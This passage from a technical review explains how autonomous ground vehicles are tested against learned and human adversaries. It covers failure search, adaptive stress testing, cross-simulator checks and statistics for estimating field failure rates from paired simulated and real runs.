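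Choosing this limit well is important because an opponent whose reward is the exact opposite of the vehicle's tends to use all its strength. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the largest disturbance is almost always such an opponent's best choice. The paper therefore adds a cooperative part to the reward, so that the opponent looks for the smallest disturbance that still causes a failure. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) instead limits the opponent according to how much damage it does per unit of disturbance. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) lets testers set a hostile car's aggressiveness anywhere between two extremes.

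Engineers training a vehicle can start with a weak opponent and strengthen it as the vehicle improves. In a test, the opponent's maximum strength should come from the written statement of the enemy's equipment and numbers. Reporting results separately for several strengths is better still, because an average would hide that a vehicle copes with two observers but always fails against three.

An opponent can also win by exploiting faults in the simulator. In the Michigan rollover simulator, where vehicles can drive through trees, an enemy vehicle could learn to take short cuts through a forest, and the scout would then learn to avoid forests for no good reason. This is optimisation bias in the opposite direction, because training favours whichever opponent does the most damage, including damage that could not happen on real ground. It produces false alarms and wastes training. Engineers should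 replay the opponent's most successful runs and check that they are physically possible, for instance by repeating them in a second simulator.

### What the opponent should try to achieve

Reversing the vehicle's reward can also produce an opponent with the wrong aim. A self-driving car typically earns reward for speed, comfort and safety, so an opponent can score well just by making the ride slow and uncomfortable. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, rewarded their opponent only for collisions. This opponent interfered with what the car perceived and could plan several steps ahead. The researchers also had to stop the car from adapting too closely to false readings, which can make it drive worse when there is no interference. They report a success rate at least 27.9% higher than earlier methods.

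In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the same group (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limited how often the opponent could act. They argued that constant interference is unrealistic and that real danger is concentrated in a few moments. The opponent had a fixed number of attacks and had to learn when to use them, which addresses the problem of the randomly timed outage at the fork. The car that trained against it collided in 3.67% of runs under the standard conditions, a 46.1% reduction compared with other methods. Both studies used only simulated road traffic, and the software controlled only the car's acceleration.

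Causing collisions would also be the wrong goal for a scouting vehicle's simulated adversary, because a real enemy may be satisfied with delaying or spotting the vehicle. *An integrated swarm intelligence simulation for resilient autonomous systems* (2018), a project supported by the US Air Force, based the enemy's aims on the mission. The blue team had to collect intelligence and report back with few losses. The red team tried to limit what blue learned and make it use as much fuel and equipment as possible.

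### The Delaware model city

In an early study, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) took adversarial training from simulation to physical model cars at 1:25 scale. They wanted to reduce delays at a roundabout that two groups of cars entered from different roads. Their learned policy controlled the acceleration of the lead car in each group, and the other cars followed a standard formula that imitates human drivers.

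The team trained seven policies in a traffic simulator. One trained without disturbances, and three trained with random noise in the commands sent to the cars, in the readings the policy received about traffic, or in both. The last three faced a learned opponent that could alter the commands, the readings or both, within a small fixed limit. The opponent's reward was the negative of the policy's. In simulation, the team tracked how the reward grew during training and watched what the cars did. The policies learned to slow one group of cars to let the other pass.

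The researchers then moved the policies to the University of Delaware's model city with no further training. A central computer ran the policy, using each car's position from a motion-capture system. The researchers replaced the opponent with a random delay of up to four seconds before releasing each group.

| Disturbance in training | Trials | Average travel time | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned policy (all cars follow the formula) | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
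| None | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Random noise in commands | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
| Random noise in readings | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Opponent alters commands | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Opponent alters readings | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Opponent alters both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

Chalaki and colleagues conclude that training with an opponent led to considerably better performance after the transfer than training with random noise. The travel times support this, but training without any disturbance also beat random noise, and the two crash-free policies trained with an opponent were only about 3% faster than the policy trained without disturbance. The fastest policy had 10 crashes in 26 trials. Chalaki and colleagues report that its cars accelerated especially fast and that several accidents were catastrophic.

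The reward may help explain the crashes. It penalised standing still, crawling, jerky driving and speeding, but had no separate penalty for collisions. The opponent therefore gained nothing directly by causing one, and the cars had little chance to learn how to avoid crashes under attack. Each row of the table also came from only one trained policy, so a second round of training might have put the crashes in a different row. Even after 29 trials without a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about 10% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

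### People playing the enemy

People can play the enemy inside a simulator by controlling its vehicles or choosing where its observers wait. They need no training in the software's reward system, and they can act on a hunch, for example by using bushes as roadblocks after seeing the scout hesitate at a bush. The test is fair only if the players have the same information a real enemy would. A player who sees the whole map, including the scout, doesn't have to search for it.

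Human players are slow, however. The invented mission lasts between 50 and 90 minutes, so one team of players can complete fewer than ten missions in an eight-hour day. A thousand missions, which a computer could run overnight, would take more than a hundred working days. The players also improve as they go. Suppose the vehicle succeeds in eight of the first ten missions and four of the last ten. The last ten are a better guide than the 60% average to how the vehicle would perform against an enemy who has studied it, so testers should record the order of the results.

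The adversary's skill also matters, because a vehicle that beats a beginner may still lose to an expert. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones trained by reinforcement learning competed against an expert human pilot in real four-player races. The equivalent in a military test would be players who know both the enemy's tactics and the vehicle's weaknesses. Once these players find a tactic that works, engineers can script it and repeat it thousands of times.

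### Preparing for the wrong enemy

A vehicle trained against one modelled enemy may be no safer against another. If the invented vehicle trained only against observers on the track, it would learn to use the wood, where it succeeds in 80% of runs. But if the observers were in the wood, this training would reduce its success rate from 90% with the old software to 38%.

Vinitsky and colleagues found the same problem in simulated walking and hopping robots. They repeated the training from different random starting points, each time with a new opponent, and then swapped the opponents. Policies that scored well against their own opponent did very badly against opponents from other runs. Policies that had trained with three opponents at once still did well after the swap.

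Those three opponents might simply have been weaker, so the researchers also tested the robots under new combinations of friction settings. The hopping robot's average score was 472 after ordinary training, 913 after training with one opponent and 1,598 with three. A four-legged robot gained much less from the extra opponents, scoring 2,908, 3,206 and 3,272 in the same three conditions. The hopping robot's results began to decline with more than three opponents.

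Varied opponents do not help much if they stop learning. Suppose the invented vehicle trains equally often against stationary observers on the track and in the wood. The track gives it an average of 69% and the wood 59%, so it learns to always take the track. An opponent who notices this can still hold it to 48%. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the opponents kept learning along with the robot, so they could exploit such a habit.

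Many recent projects create variety through self-play, in which software trains against current or earlier versions of itself. *KlaskTron* (2026), a physical platform for a two-player game, found that training only against the best opponent so far was unstable because the opponents varied too little. Drawing opponents from a pool of earlier versions worked. But copies of one driver can share its weaknesses, so *TerraZero* (2026) mixes learned drivers with scripted ones, pedestrians, crashed cars and construction zones. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) assigns some cars to probe the others, and they must probe harder as the others adapt.

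Results from training against learned opponents are mixed. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuers trained against a fixed target caught it reliably but did much worse against learned targets and crashed far more often. Training against varied learned opponents improved results against unfamiliar ones, although one group of pursuers still failed against the most agile target. *AgilePE* (2026), also on drones, found that training against the opponent's current version gave better results on average than training against its past versions. Which evader did best depended on the pursuer it faced. For ordinary driving, *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from self-play, even after twice as many training updates.

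Engineers can also hold some simulated opponents back for the final test. They can use one group of opponents for training, a second to choose between versions of the software, and a third only once, after all the choices are final. A separate team should build the third group, preferably by a different method, because opponents from the same training program may behave in similar ways.

The number of opponents matters more here than the number of runs, because a thousand runs against one opponent mainly measure how the vehicle performs against that opponent. If a vehicle holds up against five held-back opponents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of enemies that could defeat it is still 45%, even on the generous assumption that the five are a random sample of possible enemies.

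### Ground vehicles against learned opponents

In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race against four cars scripted to always steer towards the widest gap. They then tested it against that script and against two learned driving policies it had not encountered in training. In simulation, it overtook in 88% of 300 attempts, compared with 55% for a car trained alone. On a real track, the figures were 87% and 56%. The car had therefore learned to overtake opponents in general, not just those following one script.

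The results in simulation and on the real track matched closely, but the real task was easier, which may have hidden a loss of performance. In simulation, the car's top speed was a third higher than its opponent's. On the real track, steering delays forced the researchers to slow the car, and they slowed the opponent even more, so the car's top speed was twice its opponent's. Steiner and colleagues also noticed that the learned opponents helped avoid collisions as the car passed, which an enemy would have no reason to do.

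In the drone races of *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones flying learned policies never failed or collided in simulation, but they did in real races. The researchers found it hard to predict how a policy would perform against a new opponent, because its results depend on what the other drone does.

*Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) also moved learned pursuers and evaders to real ground robots without retraining, using teams of three small wheeled robots in a 3.2 by 2 metre arena. The robots pursued and evaded each other in complex ways, but one game ended because the safety software left no robot able to get past the others. Such a result reflects the safety rules more than either side's tactics. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a road simulator to physical vehicles so that testers can transfer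 adversarial scenarios to them.

Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, used data from a real, full-size racing car at speeds of up to 256 kilometres per hour. Their software considers 36 possible paths and predicts how opponents will respond to each. The median error in predicted position after three seconds was 0.78 metres, but the mean was 2.55 metres because some predictions were far off. In simulation, the software succeeded in 88.3% of its encounters with other cars. The researchers also compared its prediction with an overtaking manoeuvre on the real track, and the two agreed.

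None of these ground vehicles had to cope with mud, vegetation or hidden ditches. Their opponents also had a reason to avoid damage, whereas an enemy might sacrifice a cheap vehicle to ram a scout.

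## Searching for failures and repeating them in a second simulator

An adversary model determines how the opponent behaves, but testers still have to choose which scenarios to run. Choosing them at random works poorly when serious failures are rare. Suppose the invented scouting vehicle rolls over half the time when side slope, speed and soil softness are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, and never otherwise. If the three conditions vary evenly and independently, the vehicle rolls over on average in one mission in 2,000. A thousand random missions would then have a 61% chance of including no rollovers.

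Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. It finds failures much faster, but the number it finds does not measure how often the vehicle will fail, and some failures may exist only in the simulator.

### How guided search works

A guided search needs parameters that define each scenario, a score for how close a run came to failure, and a loop that proposes harder scenarios. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a guided search to test PeVi, which warns drivers about pedestrians. In every scenario, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five parameters define the rest: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and two coordinates for where the pedestrian starts.

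Each run receives three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone in front of the car, and the shortest time to collision. Unlike a pass or fail result, these scores can show whether a small change in speed made the situation more dangerous.

The evolutionary search starts with ten scenarios. It picks some of the more dangerous ones as parents, mixes their parameter values, changes some of the results at random and simulates the new scenarios. It then keeps the best ten and repeats the process for 150 minutes. One scenario beats another if it is at least as dangerous on all three scores and more dangerous on at least one. Borg and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of two simulators and collected 800 scenarios. All of them ended in a collision or a near miss, and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian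 in 465 of them.

For the invented scout, the parameters could include when the jamming starts, where the observers are and how wet the soil is. The score could be the smallest gap between a wheel and a ditch, and it has to change gradually as the danger grows. It has to be calculated from the simulator's record of where the ditch is. A vehicle that cannot detect a ditch under grass behaves the same whether it passes one metre away or ten, so its own readings could not guide the search towards a failure.

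A search can also keep finding the same kind of failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of searching for failures in an emergency-braking system and grouped the failures by features such as speed and closest distance. One method used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a scenario's score so that the search can skip many simulations. It found an average of 164 failures per search, compared with 76 for a search that simulated everything in detail. But its failures covered only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed search. Counting the kinds of failure as well as the total therefore helps engineers decide what to repair.

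Extra information about the software can help the search. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) directed their search towards the parts of a rover's camera image that most affected its steering, and the search's success rate rose from 54% to 70%.

### Adaptive stress testing

Evolutionary search usually scores only how close a run came to failure, so it may return a scenario that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. It treats a run as a sequence of random disturbances, such as a burst of dust or a slipping wheel. Let *p*(*x*ₜ) be the probability of disturbance *x*ₜ, given the situation at step *t*. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the method looks for the one with the largest value of

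log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ)

A learning agent usually does the searching. At each step it chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. The reward is zero or negative, and it is lower for less probable disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives a further penalty, which grows with the vehicle's distance from failing.

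Suppose the invented scout drives into a ditch in two simulated runs. In the first, the lidar loses ten scans in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. In the second, the scout meets a dust cloud (probability 0.02) and then a wheel slips (0.05). If these events are independent, their combined probability is one in ten billion in the first run and one in 1,000 in the second. An evolutionary search that scored only the distance to the ditch would rank the two runs equally.

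The ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. Real dust tends to block many scans in a row. If a lost scan is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of losing ten in a row rises to about 4%, and the lidar failure becomes the more likely of the two. The probability of the most likely path can also be much lower than the overall chance of failure, because thousands of less likely paths may together contribute more.

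The agent chooses each disturbance during the run, so it can respond to what the vehicle does. It resembles the trained opponents of the previous section in this way, except that it is penalized for improbable moves. Evolutionary search often sets the scenario's parameters before the run, which makes a failure easier to repeat and explain.

### From failures found to a failure rate

The emergency-braking tests in *SimFusion* show that a count of failures is a poor measure of safety by itself. Sorokin and colleagues ran four search methods for three hours each on the same braking software, and confirmed every failure in the same detailed simulator. The share of tests that ended in a confirmed failure was 2.5% for a search in a simpler simulator, 21% for a search in the detailed simulator, 53% for a search with the surrogate and 60% for their own method.

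To turn search results into a failure rate, testers have to weight each scenario by how often it would occur in the real world. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Khor and Weng describe it as a remedy for failures too rare to appear in ordinary random samples. The estimated rate is

*F* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

where the sum runs over *n* tested scenarios, *f*(*s*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, *p*(*s*) is the scenario's real-world probability and *q*(*s*) is the probability with which the testers chose it.

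In the rollover example, the dangerous combination of slope, speed and soil occurs on one mission in 1,000. Suppose testers run 1,000 missions and deliberately give half of them this combination. The vehicle rolls over in about 250, a raw rate of 25%. Each of these 250 missions has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.05%, which matches the true rate of one in 2,000. Random testing would need about 670,000 missions to estimate the rate as precisely.

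The method is unreliable if the testers have misjudged which conditions are dangerous. Missions outside the dangerous combination each have a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected rollover among them would raise the estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%.

Testers also have to know *q*, which is difficult with an evolutionary search because each proposal depends on earlier results. They can instead use the search only to find the dangerous conditions, then draw a fresh sample from a distribution they have written down. The sample must include every condition in which the vehicle might fail, even those the search missed. Khor and Weng point out that *p* is also unknown in practice, though testers can estimate it for slopes, soil and weather from surveys and records. The result is still a failure rate in the simulator, so an error in the tyre model affects it directly.

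### An enemy's choices have no known frequencies

No survey can supply *p* for an enemy. If the observers watch the track in a share *w* of missions and the wood in the rest, the success rate of the invented scout, which always takes the track, is

*S* = 0.90 − 0.42*w*

The 69% given earlier assumes that *w* is one half, but the result could be anywhere from 48% to 90%, depending on *w*. Records of past ambushes would not establish *w*, because they describe how an enemy treated other vehicles. Fielding the vehicle can also change *w*, which moves towards 1 if the enemy notices that the scout never uses the wood.

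Testers can still weight natural conditions, such as weather and soil, by how often they occur. They can estimate the success rate averaged over those conditions, once against observers on the track and once against observers in the wood, and report the two rates separately.

Adaptive stress testing has the same difficulty, since it needs a probability for every disturbance. An opponent may choose an attack because it is rare and nobody has prepared for it. Testers could rank attacks by the resources the enemy needs, measured in minutes of jamming, mines or observers, rather than by probability, and look for the attack that defeats the vehicle with the fewest resources. A written statement of the enemy's equipment can provide the information needed, but this method does not produce a failure rate.

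### Comparing two vehicles fairly

Suppose an army is choosing between two scouting vehicles. Engineers search for scenarios in which vehicle A fails, find 50, and repeat them with vehicle B, which fails in only 20. This does not show that B is better, because the search selected the scenarios in which A fails. A search against B might also find 50 failures, and A might pass most of those scenarios.

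*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compares test methods that cover the same scenarios and differ only in which they try first or most often. It proves that if nothing is known about the robot, neither of two such methods can be expected to reach a given result in fewer runs than the other. For every conceivable robot that fails on steep slopes, there is another that fails only on flat ground, so testing slopes first finds failures sooner in one and later in the other.

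Guided search works on real vehicles because they do not behave arbitrarily. A truck that nearly rolls over at 6 metres per second, for example, is likely to be in more danger at 7. The theorem is more useful as a warning that a search that worked well on one robot may not work well on the next. Weng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a newer method made a car running Apollo, a driving software stack, collide after fewer runs than adaptive stress testing needed. By their argument, that result need not hold for other software.

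The theorem does not apply when two tests allow the opponent different actions, so testers need another sound way to tell whether one is more aggressive. Weng and colleagues reject two common measures, the size of the disturbance and the share of runs that end in failure, because a robot can pass the test that either measure ranks as harsher and still fail the milder one. For example, heavy jamming might make the invented scout stop safely until the signal returns, while slight interference that it does not detect might shift its estimated position by a few metres and send it into a ditch.

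Their alternative is to find all the starting conditions from which the robot stays safe in nearly every run. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 only if every starting condition that is safe under test 1 is also safe under test 2, and some conditions are safe only under test 2. If each test has safe starting conditions that the other lacks, the two cannot be ranked. To confirm a set of safe conditions, testers need 299 runs in a row that start in the set and never leave it. By the formula given earlier for runs without a failure, this gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs starting in the set would leave it.

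Finding the set takes far more work. Five conditions with ten levels each give 100,000 starting points, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. They also give no single correct level of aggressiveness. An army can still use their approach to compare two vehicles more fairly, by testing both against an opponent with the same abilities and mapping where each one survives. If one vehicle survives everywhere the other does and in other places too, it is better against that opponent. Otherwise, the choice depends on where the army expects to use the vehicle.

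### Borg's two simulators

A search, like a trained opponent, may exploit faults in the simulator. Borg and colleagues checked for this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by repeating the failures found in each one in the other. They used the same PeVi software in both and removed most of the scenery to minimize differences between the simulators.

| Where the search found the failures | Failures | Also failed in the other simulator | Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | No longer dangerous |
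|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Testers who only repeated Pro-SiVIC's failures in PreScan would have concluded that the simulators largely agreed, while those who only repeated PreScan's failures in Pro-SiVIC would have concluded the opposite. Many of PreScan's failures disappeared in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which was due to how the simulators moved them and not to what PeVi detected.

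The results from the two simulators also suggested different repairs. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 kilometres per hour. In Pro-SiVIC, they depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only shared pattern was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 kilometres per hour or more. Some of the disagreement may have come from the test equipment, since about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages never reached PeVi. Borg and colleagues compensated by running each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and using the most common result.

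### Digital siblings and simulator ensembles

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined results from two simulators, which they called digital siblings, into one forecast. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. One simulator, BeamNG, models a car as masses joined by springs, and the other, Udacity, treats it as a rigid body. The team searched for difficult roads in each simulator, then ran every road in both. They grouped similar roads and multiplied the two failure rates for each group. If a network failed on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined figure was 40%.

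The team compared these forecasts with a third simulator, a digital copy of a 1:16-scale car. Each network came in two versions, one trained on simulated images and the other on images altered to look real, which gave six cases. In four of them, the combined forecast correlated better with the third simulator than the forecast from either simulator alone. In the best case, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In one case, the combined forecast correlated less well than either individual forecast, at 0.45 against 0.47 and 0.52.

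Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates reduces false alarms but increases false passes. If a network fails on 90% of a group's roads in one simulator and on none in the other, the combined figure is zero. A developer with limited time may accept this, but an army that wants to know how a vehicle could be defeated should not dismiss failures because they appear in only one simulator.

In the siblings method, each search uses only one simulator and may spend hours on failures that the other will not reproduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduces MultiSim, which uses two simulators within the same search. It runs each road in both and favours roads where the car does badly in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator.

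The best pair of simulators depended heavily on the software under test. A failure counted as valid if it appeared in all three of the study's simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the small car, 99% of failures were valid for one network but only 25% for another. The researchers assume that valid failures are true defects in the driving software, but they did not check this on a real car.

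### What agreement is worth

*SimFusion* uses the second simulator to save time. It pairs a fast simulator, which gives the driving software perfect information about its surroundings, with a detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict when the results would match. The search then runs a scenario in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the detailed simulator. Much of the gain came from using both simulators, because SimFusion found only 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random.

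The two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most scenarios were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7%. Calculations from the paper's precision and recall figures show that if the simulators had reported failures at the same rates but independently of each other, they would have agreed on about 78% and 67% of scenarios. Agreement was therefore no better than chance for the first system and slightly worse for the second. Any report of agreement between simulators should include this comparison, or at least give the results for failures separately.

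Passes in the less detailed simulator were also unreliable. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the highway cases failed.

A disagreement between the simulators is most useful as a warning that the result depends on something in one of them. If the hypothetical scout vehicle slides off a bend in only one simulator, engineers can compare the tyre forces at that moment, identify the friction value responsible and measure it on real ground. Until then, the bend belongs on the list for field tests. Repeating only the failures can expose false alarms, but engineers should also repeat some of the passes to find scenarios that the first simulator wrongly passed.

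### When both simulators are wrong

Two simulators that share an assumption can give the same wrong result. Suppose each misses 20% of a vehicle's real failures. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 4% of failures escape both. But if neither can simulate a ditch hidden under grass, and this accounts for everything they miss, the full 20% escapes both. The second simulator then finds no failures that the first missed, but its agreement makes the results seem more reliable.

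Making simulators alike for a fair comparison can build the same assumptions into each of them. Biagiola and colleagues gave their simulators the same scenery, a two-lane asphalt road on a flat green plane. This made it easier to attribute differences to the simulators, but no failure caused by a slope, a shadow or a muddy surface could appear in any of them.

The second simulator should therefore differ from the first in whatever might have caused the failure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners likewise described fidelity as dependent on the purpose of the test. If the vehicle failed to detect a ditch, testers need a second lidar and vegetation model, preferably built by a different team from different measurements. A second tyre model would not help. If the failure involves an enemy, they also need a different adversary model,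 because running the same scripted ambush in a new simulator repeats every assumption about how the enemy behaves.

### Search tools built for cars

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cars on roads. The white paper *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, August 2026), from the Munich research institute fortiss, considers what armies could take from such work. It argues that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave when an adversary is present. By this standard, passing thousands of simulated missions in rain and fog would not show how a vehicle responds to jamming.

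The paper reviews OpenSBT, a free search tool that fortiss maintains and that both MultiSim and *SimFusion* run on. Researchers have tried it on emergency braking in two simulators, one of them with the car-parts maker DENSO. Sofia and colleagues say the search mechanism transfers directly to defence. Engineers would score the effect of jamming or false satellite signals instead of the distance to a collision. But Sofia and colleagues list jamming, spoofing and sensor loss as next steps, so nobody has yet validated the tool under the conditions that matter most to an army.

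The institute is assessing its own product, and Andrea Stocco, who co-wrote the white paper, also co-wrote the studies of digital siblings, MultiSim and *SimFusion*. Independent trials would strengthen the case. The transfer also requires a believable simulation of the jammer and of how the vehicle's receiver responds to it, which is harder than changing the score. MultiSim and *SimFusion* set a scenario's parameters before the run starts, whereas a real enemy can watch the vehicle and move the jammer. Sofia and colleagues want researchers to begin adversarial tests in 2026 and 2027, then turn the failures they find into an open benchmark by 2029.

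## Comparing simulated and field runs and estimating field performance

Testing in a second simulator can reveal that a result depends on the first one's physics, but testers need the real vehicle to check whether either simulator is right. They do this with paired runs, in which they run the same scenario in simulation and on the real vehicle and compare the outcomes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 55 used a reference with real scenes, real sensing and real control, and a recorded drive could count as such a reference.

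Field runs are slow and expensive, so an army may manage 40, compared with a thousand simulated runs. Testers can use those 40 to correct the simulated failure rate, but only if they choose the runs properly.

### Choosing and matching the runs

Testers should choose the scenarios at random, before they see any field results. If they pick new scenarios as results come in, they can easily end up choosing ones that confirm what they already believe about the simulator. A random draw also lets them calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be.

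The scenarios drawn for field runs have to include some that the vehicle passed in simulation, since only those can turn out to be false passes. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports track tests of a self-driving car in some scenarios that it had failed in simulation, some that it had barely passed and some that it had passed safely.

Testers can save field runs by repeating only the simulated passes that showed signs of trouble, such as sharp steering or unusually high uncertainty in the car's software. This method, which *Mind the Gap!* (2021) examined, misses any failures among the other passes. A scout that does not detect a hidden ditch shows no such signs, so testers who use this method should also repeat some of the other passes in the field.

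The conditions of the simulated and field runs also have to match. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room in 3D, loaded the scan into a simulator, and gave a small wheeled robot the same starting points, headings and goals in both places. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulated scores predicted real ones better when the simulation matched the real test conditions.

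Since testers can't control a hillside's soil moisture, they can measure it on the day of the field run and rerun the simulation with that value. They should keep the original result, because comparing it with the field run shows how well the test predicted field performance. If the rerun comes closer to the field result, the improvement shows how much of the error came from assuming the wrong soil moisture. The simulated and field opponents also have to match, with observers in the same places and jamming at the same times. If the people playing the enemy improvise, the outcomes may differ even if the simulator is accurate.

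Even a perfect simulator will sometimes disagree with the field by chance. If a vehicle fails a scenario half the time both in simulation and in the field, a single simulated run and a single field run will have different outcomes half the time. Repeating the scenario separates chance from bias. If the vehicle fails 50 of 100 simulated repeats and all five field repeats, chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because a vehicle with a 50% failure rate would fail five runs in a row only 3% of the time. Real runs can vary a lot. In one of the track scenarios from 2020, the car's minimum distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs.

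Repeating scenarios uses up field time. For estimating an overall failure rate, 40 different scenarios are usually better than eight scenarios run five times each, so testers might repeat a handful and run the rest once. Simulated runs are easier to repeat. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2-centimetre square. They also used the same random seed in the simulated and real runs, because the software used randomness.

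### Precision, recall and a trap

The hypothetical scouting vehicle fails in 310 of 1,000 simulated runs with an adversary, a success rate of 69%. Its testers randomly select 20 failed scenarios and 20 passed ones and run each once in the field.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios in the full set | Run in the field | Failed in the field | Passed in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 310 | 20 | 15 | 5 (false alarms) |
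| Passed | 690 | 20 | 4 (false passes) | 16 |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also fail in the field, here 15/20, or 0.75. The false-pass share is the share of simulated passes that fail in the field, here 4/20, or 0.20. Both figures are rough because each is based on only 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false-pass share, for example, is about 6% to 44%.

Recall is the share of field failures that also appeared in simulation. It matters more to an army than precision does, because false passes are more dangerous than false alarms. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, take the same view of tests for self-driving cars.

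The 40 field runs include 19 failures, and 15 of those also appeared in simulation, so recall seems to be 15/19, or 0.79. But this is too high. The testers sent one in 15.5 of the failed scenarios to the field but only one in 34.5 of the passed ones, so the sample contains too few false passes. Scaled up to the full set, the results imply about 232.5 field failures among the 310 failed scenarios (310 × 0.75) and 138 among the 690 passed ones (690 × 0.20). Recall is therefore

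232.5 / (232.5 + 138) = 0.63

The simulator misses more than a third of the field failures, not a fifth. Uncertainty about the false-pass share alone means its recall could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.85.

### The field failure rate

The same weighting gives an estimate of how often the vehicle would fail in the field across all 1,000 scenarios:

0.31 × 0.75 + 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.37

Dividing the 19 failures by the 40 field runs would give 48%, which is too high because half of the field runs used scenarios that the vehicle had already failed in simulation. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

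√(0.31² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.69² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 51%. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 260 field runs, even with the best split between failed and passed scenarios.

The estimated field failure rate is 6 points higher than the simulated one, but the difference is smaller than the standard error, so the simulator's overall rate may be about right. Its results for individual scenarios are less reliable. By the same estimates, roughly 216 of the 1,000 results are wrong, and the overall rates are close partly because 78 false alarms offset some of the 138 false passes. Zhao and colleagues point out that similar failure rates in simulation and reality can come from very different failures.

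To estimate the vehicle's retained performance in the field, the testers would also need paired runs without an adversary. The new estimate is not enough, because dividing the 63% field success rate by the 92% from simulated runs without an adversary would mix the two settings.

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real failure rate into chance error in the simulated runs, chance error in the field runs, and the simulator's bias. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, and the testers want to be 95% confident that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other. They can be only 83% confident. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, mainly because the new simulated rate happens to be closer to the road rate. Most of the chance error comes from the 500 road scenarios, so more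 simulated runs can reduce it only slightly. The testers exceed 95% only after improving the simulator.

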